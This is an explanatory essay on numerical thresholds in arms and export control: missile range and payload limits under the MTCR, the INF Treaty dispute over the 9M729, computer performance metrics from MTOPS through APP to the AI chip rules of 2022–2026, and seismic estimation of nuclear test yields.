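The lighter missile gains about 18 percent more speed. Range over such distances grows roughly with the square of speed, so 280 km becomes about 390 km, with about 500 kg still on board. Removing just over 100 kg would extend the range to 300 km. These estimates leave out gravity and air resistance during the climb, but the buyer clearly could cross the threshold without redesigning the missile. Speier therefore placed Scuds in the regime's most restricted class in testimony.

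Iraq went further with the Al-Hussein, cutting the Scud-B's warhead to roughly half its weight and lengthening the tanks to hold about a quarter more propellant, which gave a range of some 600 to 650 km. Iraq could then hit Tehran, which was out of reach of its ordinary Scuds, and in 1991 it fired Al-Husseins at Israel and Saudi Arabia. After that war, the UN Security Council limited Iraq's missiles to a range of 150 km. Estimates of the lighter warhead's weight vary around 500 kg. If it weighed 450 kg, a literal reading would put the Al-Hussein below the payload limit, although it flew twice as far as a Scud-B. The trade-off rule covers this case too, because the missile could easily have carried 500 kg for 300 km.

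By the rough calculation above, the lighter warhead accounts for only about a third of the extra range. Most of the rest came from the longer tanks. Under the Annex, governments assess a vehicle by its own design with full tanks, so a government reviewing a sale of Scud-Bs would not have counted the extra propellant that the missile could hold only after the buyer lengthened its tanks. Other countries besides Iraq also rebuilt their missiles. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service reported in 2000 that some buyers of the Scud-B had learned to copy it and extend its range.

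The trade-off rule also does not specify how light a warhead to assume, or how much rebuilding counts as a trade. The United States and China disagreed over the M-11, a missile China developed for export with a stated range of 280 km. American officials argued that with a smaller warhead it could fly past 300 km carrying more than 500 kg, but China's leaders denied that it exceeded the limits. The United States imposed sanctions over transfers of M-11 technology to Pakistan. It lifted them partly in return for a written Chinese promise in 1992 to observe the guidelines, but according to Bowen it was never really sure of China's position afterwards. Russia has since advertised the export version of its Iskander missile with a range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg, just inside both limits.

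### Two categories and a test of intent

The regime sorts exports into two categories, with separate rules for factories and for weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, chemical and biological).

| Export | Rule |
|---|---|
| Factories for Category I systems | No exports "until further notice" |
| Category I: systems able to carry at least 500 kg at least 300 km, and major parts such as rocket stages and guidance sets | Strong presumption of denial |
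| Category II: other systems with a range of at least 300 km, and many fuels, materials, instruments and components | Decision case by case |
| Any missile or listed item that the exporter judges to be intended for delivering weapons of mass destruction | Strong presumption of denial |

Under the 1987 guidelines, governments may approve Category I exports, other than factories, only "on rare occasions". The buyer's government must give binding assurances, and the seller's government must take responsibility for the end use. A system that contains a Category I part usually becomes Category I itself.

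Spector (2018), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, explains that inspectors in Iraq after the 1991 war found that the country had designed chemical and biological warheads for several kinds of missile. A crude nuclear bomb has a rough minimum weight, but a useful load of nerve agent or anthrax can weigh much less than 500 kg. In 1993 (the last row of the table), members extended the regime's stated purpose to cover chemical and biological as well as nuclear weapons, and applied the presumption of denial to missiles of any size intended to deliver them. They also began to require licences for systems that could fly 300 km with a payload below 500 kg.

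The members did not lower the two original figures. In June 1991, a British minister told Parliament that the figures were meant to combat nuclear delivery systems and that Britain would look carefully at any proposal to change them (Hansard (1991)). Lower limits would also have affected the members' own trade, since Ozga notes that they regularly exported smaller missiles. A test of intent avoided this effect on trade, but it requires good intelligence about the buyer, while anyone with a missile's specifications can apply a range limit.

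The 300 km line also became a standard for which missiles countries should own. Spector credits diplomacy based on this standard with helping to end the Condor II, a joint project of Argentina, Egypt and Iraq, and with Libya's agreement in 2003 to give up its Category I missiles. In 2001, South Korea agreed with the United States to keep the range of its offensive missiles below 300 km, though later changes raised the limit. Changes of government and the end of the Cold War contributed to many of these successes. The regime did much less to slow missile development in Iran, North Korea and Pakistan, none of which were members.

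### Drones above the line

The 1987 rules covered drones as well as missiles. Armed forces later relied on large, slow drones such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, which can carry far more than 500 kg well beyond 300 km and then return to base. Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, argued in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020) that many such aircraft met the definition of Category I without posing the nuclear threat it was meant to address. He also said that members were giving up a growing market to less careful sellers outside the regime.

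In March 2018, the United States proposed to treat drones with a maximum speed below 800 km/h as Category II. The proposal defined maximum speed as the highest true airspeed the aircraft's operating limits allow, in still air and a standard atmosphere. It excluded cruise missiles by name, since some fly at about 800 km/h. Governments would still have had to decide what counted as a cruise missile, which has become harder with the spread of drones that crash into their targets.

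American diplomats took the proposal to nine meetings in two years and revised it repeatedly, but could not get all 34 other members to agree. WIC News' *US eases export rules on drone sales to allies* quotes a supporter who said one unnamed member would always block it. Ford presumably meant Russia when he referred to "a bellicose geopolitical revisionist". A single state could not have blocked a change to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules in this way.

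On 24 July 2020, the United States applied the airspeed criterion to its own exports. The change covered the Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*. Ford argued that the change broke no commitment because evidence can overcome a presumption, as with the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial. American officials would still review each sale and refuse to sell any drone that the buyer seemed likely to use for weapons of mass destruction. But Ford acknowledged that most members and observers had treated the presumption as a simple ban.

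The Biden administration kept this policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* describes a January 2025 memorandum in which President Biden went beyond drones, telling agencies to be more flexible about exporting certain Category I missiles, drones and space launchers to partners with strong export controls.

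On 15 September 2025, the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025) reported that this opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers. As of early December 2026, the United States appears to have made no further announcement on this scale, and members do not appear to have agreed to change the 300 km and 500 kg threshold.

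### Sensible updating or erosion

Defenders of these changes see them as overdue updates. Karako argues that precise guidance has made missiles and drones useful without nuclear, chemical or biological warheads, so owning one reveals much less about a country's intentions than it did in 1987. Defenders also argue that drones are aircraft, and that the United States already restricts fighter sales on human-rights and security grounds. It does seem odd to regulate a Reaper more strictly than an F-16, which is faster and can carry a nuclear bomb.

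The negotiators left out crewed aircraft partly because the market was too large to control, not because the aircraft were harmless. Moving drones into the same class as crewed aircraft may be realistic now that so many countries make them, but it does not show that the drones are safe to sell.

Turkey's membership in the regime since 1997 also weakens the commercial argument for the new policy. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that an American official told Reuters the policy would make the United States the leading drone supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". China is outside the regime, but membership alone cannot explain why American companies lost sales to Turkish ones.

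Critics object mainly to one member changing the rule for itself. Senator Bob Menendez said in 2020 that the decision weakened international export controls, and recalled that the regime had adopted strict controls on advanced drones at American urging. The United States had also been much less tolerant of other countries' interpretations. When Russia agreed to sell India's space agency rocket engines and the technology to make them, it maintained that the deal was consistent with its promise to follow the guidelines. The United States called the deal a clear violation and imposed sanctions, but it would find that position harder to defend today.

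Ford reads the word "presumption" correctly but does not adequately address "rare occasions". Overcoming a presumption for one buyer with unusually good reasons is different from setting it aside in advance for a whole class of aircraft. Still, the 2020 policy is easier to defend than its 2025 successor. It had a published threshold, a way to measure it and a stated link to the nuclear risk, so another government could check which drones it covered. The 2025 policy has no comparable threshold. The Washington Institute (2025) welcomed the change but noted that it was not yet clear whether the government would set principles for which drones it would sell and to whom. A bill in Congress would go further and abolish the presumption of denial in American law.

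### The INF Treaty and the 9M729

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty limited the missiles a state could own by range and set no payload threshold. *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker) recounts that Ronald Reagan joked at the signing on 8 December 1987 that the idea behind the treaty was "disarmingly simple". The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km, whether nuclear or conventional. The treaty called those with ranges up to 1,000 km "shorter-range" and the rest "intermediate-range", and gave the two sides 18 months to destroy the first group and three years to destroy the second.

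A ballistic missile's range was the greatest distance it had flown in a test. The other side could track such flights, but a single long test could put a missile outside the banned range. Russia's RS-26 reportedly flew slightly more than 5,500 km once, with a light payload, and only about 2,000 km in later tests. A cruise missile's range was the distance it could fly in its standard design mode before running out of fuel. A short test could not establish this distance because observers would not know how much fuel was left.

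In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia said the missile's maximum range was 480 km. In November 2018, Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, said that Russia had first flown it well over 500 km from a fixed launcher and then less than 500 km from a mobile one. The treaty allowed long flights from fixed test launchers if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, so each set of tests could look lawful, but together they would have let Russia develop a mobile, ground-launched missile with a forbidden range.

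In January 2019, Russian officers displayed the 9M729 missile's launch canister near Moscow. They said the missile was a version of a permitted one that could fly 490 km, and that its heavier warhead reduced its range by 10 km. Under the export regime's rule on trading payload for range, a government would have asked how far the 9M729 could fly with a lighter warhead, but the INF Treaty had no such rule.

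American officials did not attend the display, which could not have shown how much fuel the missile carried or how far it could fly. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, and the two governments never agreed on a joint technical examination. NATO's members endorsed the American finding. Russia had also said for years that it did not know which missile the United States meant, which weakens its account. But the United States never published its tracking data, so outsiders could not check the range either government claimed.

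Russia made its own accusations, including that American armed drones met the treaty's definition of a ground-launched cruise missile: an unmanned vehicle that carries a weapon and relies on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight. The United States replied that drones return and land. It withdrew on 2 August 2019, and both countries were then free to build what the treaty had banned. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *The political side of missiles* lists versions of the American Precision Strike Missile with ranges from 499 to 1,000 km.

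## Computer performance limits

Limits on computer speed become outdated much faster than the missile regime's figures, which have lasted since 1987 partly because the weight of a simple nuclear warhead and the distances between Middle Eastern cities hardly change. Between 1992 and 2002, the United States raised its licensing threshold for computer exports to sensitive destinations from 195 to 190,000 million operations per second. The United States and its partners also replaced the measure of speed, because ordinary computers kept catching up with the machines they wanted to control.

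### Why speed stood for military usefulness

In 1949 the United States and its allies formed the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc. Until the mid-1980s the United States hardly needed a speed threshold, because it required approval for almost every computer sold to a communist country. This became impractical when manufacturers around the world were producing millions of personal computers, and in January 1985 the US Commerce Department stopped requiring approval for models such as the IBM PC-XT. Officials then had to distinguish computers that anyone could buy in a shop from those that weapons laboratories used.

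*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the US government, traced the policy to three premises: some problems of great importance to national security require a very fast computer, some hostile countries have the scientists and armed forces to pursue such problems, and governments can effectively control who gets the computers.

Speed matters because a slow computer may produce the right answer too late. A codebreaker may need to find a key within 24 hours for the message to be useful. Aircraft designers work best when they get results overnight and can try a new shape the next morning. A missile-detection system has seconds at most. But speed is only a proxy for what a military can do. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, point out that people designed the first atomic bombs with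 slide rules, and that simulating a nuclear explosion also requires closely guarded data from real tests.

The controls worked well while the machines were rare. Goodman and colleagues found few cases in which a country of concern had secretly acquired and used a Western supercomputer during the Cold War. By the early 1980s Japanese firms were competing with American ones, and in 1984 the two governments agreed to control exports jointly. At first they kept a list of the ten or so fastest models by name. They added new machines that exceeded 100 million floating-point operations per second. (Floating-point arithmetic handles numbers in scientific notation, which physical simulations need.)

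The United States did not publish the terms, and manufacturers complained that its decisions seemed arbitrary. In December 1988, after Congress required a public definition, the Commerce Department proposed a threshold of 160 million operations per second, the theoretical peak speed of the Cray-1 supercomputer. The number therefore came from an existing product, as the cruiser limit had come from the Hawkins class.

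### Composite Theoretical Performance

In June 1990 CoCom adopted a measure called Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Its designers wanted a single number that an exporter could calculate for any computer from its hardware, without running software.

The exporter starts with the highest rate at which each processor can calculate and adjusts it for word length, the number of bits in each number. A 64-bit operation counts in full and a 32-bit operation counts as two thirds. If several processors share a memory, the fastest counts in full and each of the others at 75 percent, because processors that work together lose some time coordinating. Four processors of 1,000 MTOPS each therefore give

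1,000 + 3 × 750 = 3,250 MTOPS.

The table shows how the American threshold rose. The figures for 1992 and 1994 defined a "supercomputer". The figures from 1996 onward are the levels above which civilian buyers in "Tier 3" countries, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan, needed an individual licence.

| Date | Threshold (MTOPS) | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Agreed with Japan in 1991 |
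| 1994 | 1,500 | The United States had wanted 2,000 |
| 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 for military buyers |
| February 2000 | 12,300 | 6,500 for military buyers |
| August 2000 | 20,000 | |
| October 2000 | 28,000 | 45,000 for lower-risk "Tier 2" countries |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Announced in President Clinton's last days in office |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | Still in force in 2005 |

Most of these figures come from McLoughlin and Fergusson. The Federal Register (1994) records the increase to 1,500 and the continuing American effort to reach 2,000. The Bureau of Export Administration (2000) announced the limits of 28,000 and 45,000. The threshold rose by a factor of 974 in ten years, doubling about once a year.

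Export limits on computer performance often lagged behind the market. When Clinton visited the computer maker Silicon Graphics in February 1993, an employee asked him to raise the limits because the company's workstations now exceeded them. By 2004 most new desktop computers had ratings of 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1996 rules many of them would have needed a licence for export to China. The 190,000 MTOPS limit reportedly followed the launch of Intel's Itanium chip, because a popular server with 32 of these processors had about that rating.

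### A test for choosing a threshold

Goodman and colleagues proposed a lower bound for any sensible threshold, since a threshold below it would burden honest sellers without stopping determined buyers. They calculated the bound from the fastest computers that governments could no longer control or that countries of concern already had, whichever were faster. A computer is hard to control if it is small, sells in large numbers through many dealers, and is easy to upgrade with extra processors.

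The upper bound on the threshold is the speed required by the least demanding military application that still needs a controllable computer. If the threshold is any higher, a hostile country can legally buy a computer fast enough for that application.

In mid-1995 the study put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A group of weapons research and development applications needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of military operations, including battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, needed at least about 10,000. A threshold between roughly 5,000 and 7,000 therefore passed the test. The threshold then in force, 1,500, was too low because governments could not control many of the computers above it.

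The two bounds were moving towards each other. The study projected that the lower bound would reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, while the computing power needed for a given application never rises and tends to fall as programmers find better methods. On these estimates, uncontrollable computers would be fast enough for the first weapons applications by 1997 and for the military operations by 2000. They were already fast enough for some important work. The designers of the F-22, then America's most advanced fighter, had used a Cray computer of only 958 MTOPS.

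After that, only new and more demanding applications could justify a threshold. The study therefore recommended that the government repeat the analysis at least once a year. According to the study, most military applications were probably already possible on uncontrollable computers, or would be by 2000.

The Clinton administration's 1996 limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 matched the study's upper bound. Its limit of 2,000 for military buyers was far below the lower bound, and sellers soon evaded it. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers without the required licences and installed them at Arzamas-16, where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. A distributor in Hong Kong sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese military research institute without a licence. The United States got the Sun computer back, and after two years of talks Russia agreed to move the IBM computers to a commercial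 computing centre.

*Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, criticised the study for lacking evidence that the computers were uncontrollable and for not assessing how countries of concern could use them. The criticism is partly fair, because Goodman and colleagues had only about three months and admitted that controllability was partly a matter of judgement. But the two diversions support their view that governments had trouble controlling machines at this level.

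More seriously, GAO later found that the administration had raised thresholds according to market availability without saying which military uses it was trying to prevent. In effect, officials had used the lower bound and neglected the upper one. The House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers* (1999) warned that China could use machines as slow as 2,000 MTOPS in nuclear weapons work, though it accepted that designing a warhead did not require them.

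*High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, a follow-up to the Stanford study, found the controls still viable but much weaker. It was becoming hard to find an application that was extremely important, that a hostile country would probably pursue, and that would be severely impaired without a computer governments could still control.

### Clusters

Higher thresholds could not solve CTP's second problem. By the 1990s, users could link ordinary computers into a cluster that divided a calculation among them. A buyer could import a hundred machines, each well below the limit, and connect them after delivery. The House committee found that Chinese users were already doing this.

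A cluster can perform worse than a supercomputer with the same theoretical speed. In a weather forecast, for example, the conditions in each part of the atmosphere depend on the parts around it, so the machines must constantly exchange results and may spend much of their time waiting. Breaking a code by trying every possible key requires little such exchange, because each machine can test a different set of keys.

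CTP also overrated ordinary computers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that cheap processors had gained special instructions for pictures and sound, which perform many calculations on short numbers. These could double a computer's rating without making it better at scientific work. The formula arguably underrated vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at a time and suit many military simulations. The National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed* (2005) concluded that CTP "bears limited relationship to actual performance".

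By 2001 GAO, the Defense Science Board (a Pentagon advisory panel) and the Center for Strategic and International Studies had all recommended dropping MTOPS. The Center thought no measure would work, because users increasingly got their computing power from networks. Clinton also favoured ending the controls but kept them because Congress had written them into a 1997 law. Under that law, the president had to justify each increase in the threshold to Congress and then wait, at first for six months and later for 60 days.

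### Adjusted Peak Performance

In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which had succeeded CoCom, agreed to replace CTP with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). The United States adopted it in April 2006. The formula is

APP = sum over all processors of (operations per cycle × clock speed × weight).

The measure counts only additions and multiplications of floating-point numbers of at least 64 bits. It gives vector processors a weight of 0.9 and all others 0.3, which are rough estimates of the share of peak speed each type delivers on work of military interest. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of weighted operations per second.

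Take a machine with 10,000 ordinary processors, each performing four operations per cycle at 2 GHz, or two billion cycles per second:

10,000 × 4 × 2 billion × 0.3 = 24 trillion, or 24 WT.

This machine's score was 32 times the 2006 limit of 0.75 WT. With vector processors of the same speed, it would score 72 WT.

The score also depends on the connections between processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) tells exporters to add up all the processors if a specially designed network links them. If the network is a standard one such as Ethernet, they count only the fastest single computer, or node, in the cluster. Suppose the same 10,000 processors are in servers of four, linked by Ethernet:

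4 × 4 × 2 billion × 0.3 = 0.0096 trillion, or 0.0096 WT.

The two machines have identical processors and the same theoretical speed, but one scores 2,500 times as much as the other.

The United States deliberately gave up on controlling clusters of ordinary machines and concentrated on specialised ones that few companies could make. American officials chose 0.75 WT partly because China already had clusters of ordinary parts among the world's 500 fastest computers, and they thought it pointless to restrict what China could build for itself. They also considered which computers the American defence and energy departments used for their most demanding work. The choice therefore took account of both bounds in the Stanford test.

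### Revision by consensus

Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) remains in force, although some accounts say that another measure replaced it in 2007. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) raised the limit for computers from 29 to 70 weighted teraflops (WT), and the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department uses the same figure. As of August 2026, the Bureau still required exporters to state a computer's APP when applying for a licence.

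All 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, including Russia, must agree to a new threshold at their annual meeting in December. They agreed on 70 WT in 2021 because large business servers with 32 processor sockets were approaching the old threshold, and banks, hospitals and other customers wanted more of these servers. The members expected the new threshold to leave room for a few years' growth.

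The increase took effect in the United States on 14 March 2023, fifteen months after the decision. Such delays are common. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003), the members agreed in December 2002 to raise the limit in the general control list to 190,000 MTOPS, and the United States took a year to implement the increase. The members raised the APP limit in December 2009, but the president did not send Congress the required report until February 2011 (notice reproduced in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*). If the right threshold doubles every year, as it roughly did in the 1990s, a limit that is correct when the members agree on it is less than half what it should be fifteen months later.

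The need for consensus is a larger obstacle when members disagree about whom to restrict. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* describes proposals to work through smaller groups of like-minded countries instead. The United States acted alone at first when it restricted AI chip exports in 2022.

### Why APP misses AI chips

Nuclear simulations usually need 64-bit numbers because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Training an AI model requires much less precision, so developers mostly use 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers. A chip can perform many more calculations per second with these shorter numbers.

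The A100, which the American company Nvidia launched in 2020, performs up to 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers but only 19.5 trillion with 64-bit ones. Its APP is therefore

19.5 × 0.3 ≈ 5.9 WT,

far below the limit of 29 then in force for a computer. Eight A100s linked in one server would score about 47 WT, but that figure reflects the kind of arithmetic AI developers use least. A chip that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic at all scores zero, however good it is at AI.

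The drafters of Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) excluded arithmetic on short numbers because it inflated the scores of home computers. Sixteen years later, this was the arithmetic the United States most wanted to control. Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), the measure that APP replaced, would have counted each 16-bit operation as half of a 64-bit one, so in this respect it was better suited to AI than APP.

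### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* introduced limits for individual chips, aimed mainly at China. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls* describes two new entries in the American control list, one for powerful chips and one for computers that contain them. The measure of processing power is now called Total Processing Performance (TPP):

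TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length.

The A100's score is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The chip can do twice as many operations with 8-bit numbers, but 624 × 8 gives the same result. Multiplying by bit length prevents a manufacturer from changing the score by quoting speeds for shorter numbers.

A chip needed a licence for China if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. The A100's connections run at exactly 600 GB/s, so the rule based both limits on an existing product. The interconnect limit addressed the old problem of clusters. Companies train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slower connections leave the chips idle.

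Because the rule applied only to chips that met both conditions, a manufacturer could avoid it by making a chip that failed one. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its connections slowed to 400 GB/s. It later did the same with its more powerful H100, selling the result as the H800. The H800's TPP was more than three times the limit, but the chip needed no licence.

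The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) closed this gap. It dropped the interconnect limit, so any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence. It added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 fell into the strictest class if its performance density was at least 5.92.

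The density threshold prevents a manufacturer from escaping the TPP limit by making smaller chips. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and an area of 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 19.4. If Nvidia cut the design into quarters, each chip would have a TPP of about 3,950, below the limit of 4,800. But its area would also be a quarter as large, so its density would still be 19.4 and it would still need a licence.

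Less powerful data-centre chips could also need a licence or a notification to the government if they had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of 2.9.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Connections (GB/s) | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
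| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No licence | Licence |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | 2.9 | No licence | No licence |

The H20 was poor at training but had faster memory than the H100. Memory speed matters a great deal when a finished model writes text, because the chip must reread much of the model for each new word or part of a word. Neither TPP nor density measures memory speed. In April 2025 the US government began requiring licences for the H20 anyway, then said in July that it would grant them.

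The 2023 rule also treated data-centre chips more strictly than those for home computers, although a fast gaming graphics card can do AI work too. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, told the government that the problem of telling the two apart was partly unsolvable. Nvidia's best gaming card had a TPP of about 5,300, above the main limit, so the company made a version for China with about 4,700.

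General-purpose processors are also approaching the limits, as they did with the earlier MTOPS limits. *A Growing Yard*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identified 13 of Intel's Xeon data-centre processors that might need an expedited licence for China. It found that a few other chips, including three general-purpose processors from Tachyum, might need a full licence. Their designers were making them better at AI so that customers would not need specialised chips.

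### The rules in late 2026

The chip thresholds still determine which exports need a licence, but the government has changed how it reviews applications. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for some exports to China and Macau with a case-by-case review. To qualify for this review, chips must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip reads and writes data in memory.

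The policy names two chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, just inside both limits. A chip can therefore have more than four times the TPP at which a licence is required and still be eligible for one.

The exporter must show that American customers will not have to wait for their orders and that its shipments of the product to China and Macau will be at most half its shipments to American customers. An independent American laboratory must also check the chips' performance, though it may test a sample from each batch. This testing is stricter than the usual method for APP, which relies on manufacturers' published specifications.

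A performance limit also does not restrict who uses a chip after it is delivered. Instead of importing a chip, a Chinese company could rent time on one in Malaysia over the internet. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced restrictions on this practice.

The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. It also requires a licence to export such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers.

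The government now has to know about a data centre's customers as well as its hardware. Total Processing Performance (TPP) cannot help with this because it measures the speed of one chip, not how much computing a customer uses over time. Some proposals would therefore limit total training computation instead.

### Buying time and steering design

Supporters argue that such limits delay rivals. Goodman and colleagues thought the Cold War controls on fast computers had been "effective beyond reasonable expectations". McLoughlin and Fergusson say that the poor state of Soviet-bloc technology after the Cold War confirmed CoCom's effect, although central planning surely contributed. Even controls that rivals partly evade can make them pay more and wait longer. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a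 lack of money.

Critics reply that manufacturers design products to fit just under the limits and that buyers learn to use those products well. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers arranged the work so that the chips could keep calculating while they exchanged data, which avoided much of the delay that the slower connections would have caused. The A800 and H800 had been legal to export for about a year at most, but customers who bought them in that time kept the chips and the experience they had gained from using them.

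American industry has also long argued that lost sales strengthen foreign competitors, because companies use profits from today's chips to develop the next ones. This argument was weak in the MTOPS era, since China bought only about 3 percent of American exports of computers and components in 2004. It is stronger for AI chips, because China is a much larger market and restrictions on imports give its own chipmakers a reason to expand.

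The history of these rules suggests that the delay they cause depends heavily on which feature a government limits. In 2022 the United States restricted the speed of connections between chips, and engineers found that software could partly make up for slower connections. The 2023 rule was harder to get around because it restricted processing power directly, and software cannot easily make up for a large loss of it. But the 2023 rule did not limit memory bandwidth, and Nvidia gave its H20 chip plenty of it.

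## Nuclear test limits: 150 kilotons and zero

In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. For most of the Cold War, neither country could put instruments beside the other's tests, so each had to judge the other's compliance from tremors recorded thousands of kilometres away. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 set the limit at zero.

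### A blank in the text

Timerbaev, a member of the Soviet delegation, recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that the two sides wrote the 1974 treaty in about three weeks and left the threshold blank. Soviet weapons officials had wanted a sliding scale that allowed one or two tests above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on down. The diplomats dropped this, partly because it would have needed stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept.

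Nixon and Brezhnev agreed on 150 kilotons at their summit that July, but accounts of the bargaining differ. Bill Hyland, a former deputy to Henry Kissinger, told Timerbaev ten years later that the American military had wanted 600 kilotons and that Kissinger had brought the figure down to 200 and then 150. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) write in *The Politics of Verification* that the figure rose, with the US arms control agency recommending 75 kilotons, Nixon proposing 100, and the defense secretary insisting on at least 150.

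Neither account gives a technical reason for choosing 150 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine think the limit appealed to Washington because it hardly affected American weapons work and removed a Soviet advantage. The Soviet Union could test megaton weapons on an Arctic island, while very large tests in Nevada damaged buildings in Las Vegas. The limit also did not take effect until 31 March 1976, and both countries used the delay to test large warheads.

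### From a tremor to a yield

Seismologists usually start with the P wave, a pulse of compression that travels through the Earth and reaches a recording station first. They calculate its magnitude as

m = log₁₀(A/T) + C,

where A is the height of the wave in nanometres, T is the length of one cycle in seconds, and C corrects for distance. They average the results from many stations and convert the average into a yield with a formula based on explosions of known size. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, gave this one for large tests in Nevada:

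log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25m − 4.95.

A 150-kiloton test in Nevada should therefore register a seismic magnitude of about 5.70. Because the scale is logarithmic, an error of 0.1 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by a third.

The same explosion also produces a stronger P wave in some places than in others. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), written for Congress, explains that the rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot, and perhaps partly molten, so it absorbs much of the wave's energy. The rock under the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is old, cold and solid, and transmits the wave well. American scientists saw this effect in 1965, when they set off an 80-kiloton explosion called Longshot on an Alaskan island and the Nevada formula put its yield at 300 kilotons.

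To correct for the difference, analysts subtract a "bias" from the Soviet magnitude before they apply the formula. Suppose a Soviet test registers 6.1. With a bias of 0.35, the estimate is

1.25 × (6.1 − 0.35) − 4.95 ≈ 2.24, or about 173 kilotons.

With a bias of 0.45, it is

1.25 × (6.1 − 0.45) − 4.95 ≈ 2.11, or about 130 kilotons.

One analyst would report a violation and the other would not, even though they agree on the recording and their values for the rock differ by only 0.1. The table applies the same formula to other cases.

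| Bias subtracted | Magnitude 5.8 | Magnitude 6.1 | Magnitude 6.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 kt | 473 kt | 631 kt |
| 0.2 | 112 kt | 266 kt | 355 kt |
| 0.35 | 73 kt | 173 kt | 230 kt |
| 0.45 | 55 kt | 130 kt | 173 kt |

### The charge of cheating

Soon after the limit took effect, the largest Soviet tests had a seismic magnitude of about 5.8. Within a few years, the largest reached 6.2. Some American officials inferred that the Soviet Union had first tested up to the limit and then exceeded it. In March 1987, President Reagan reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests were "a likely violation" of the treaty.

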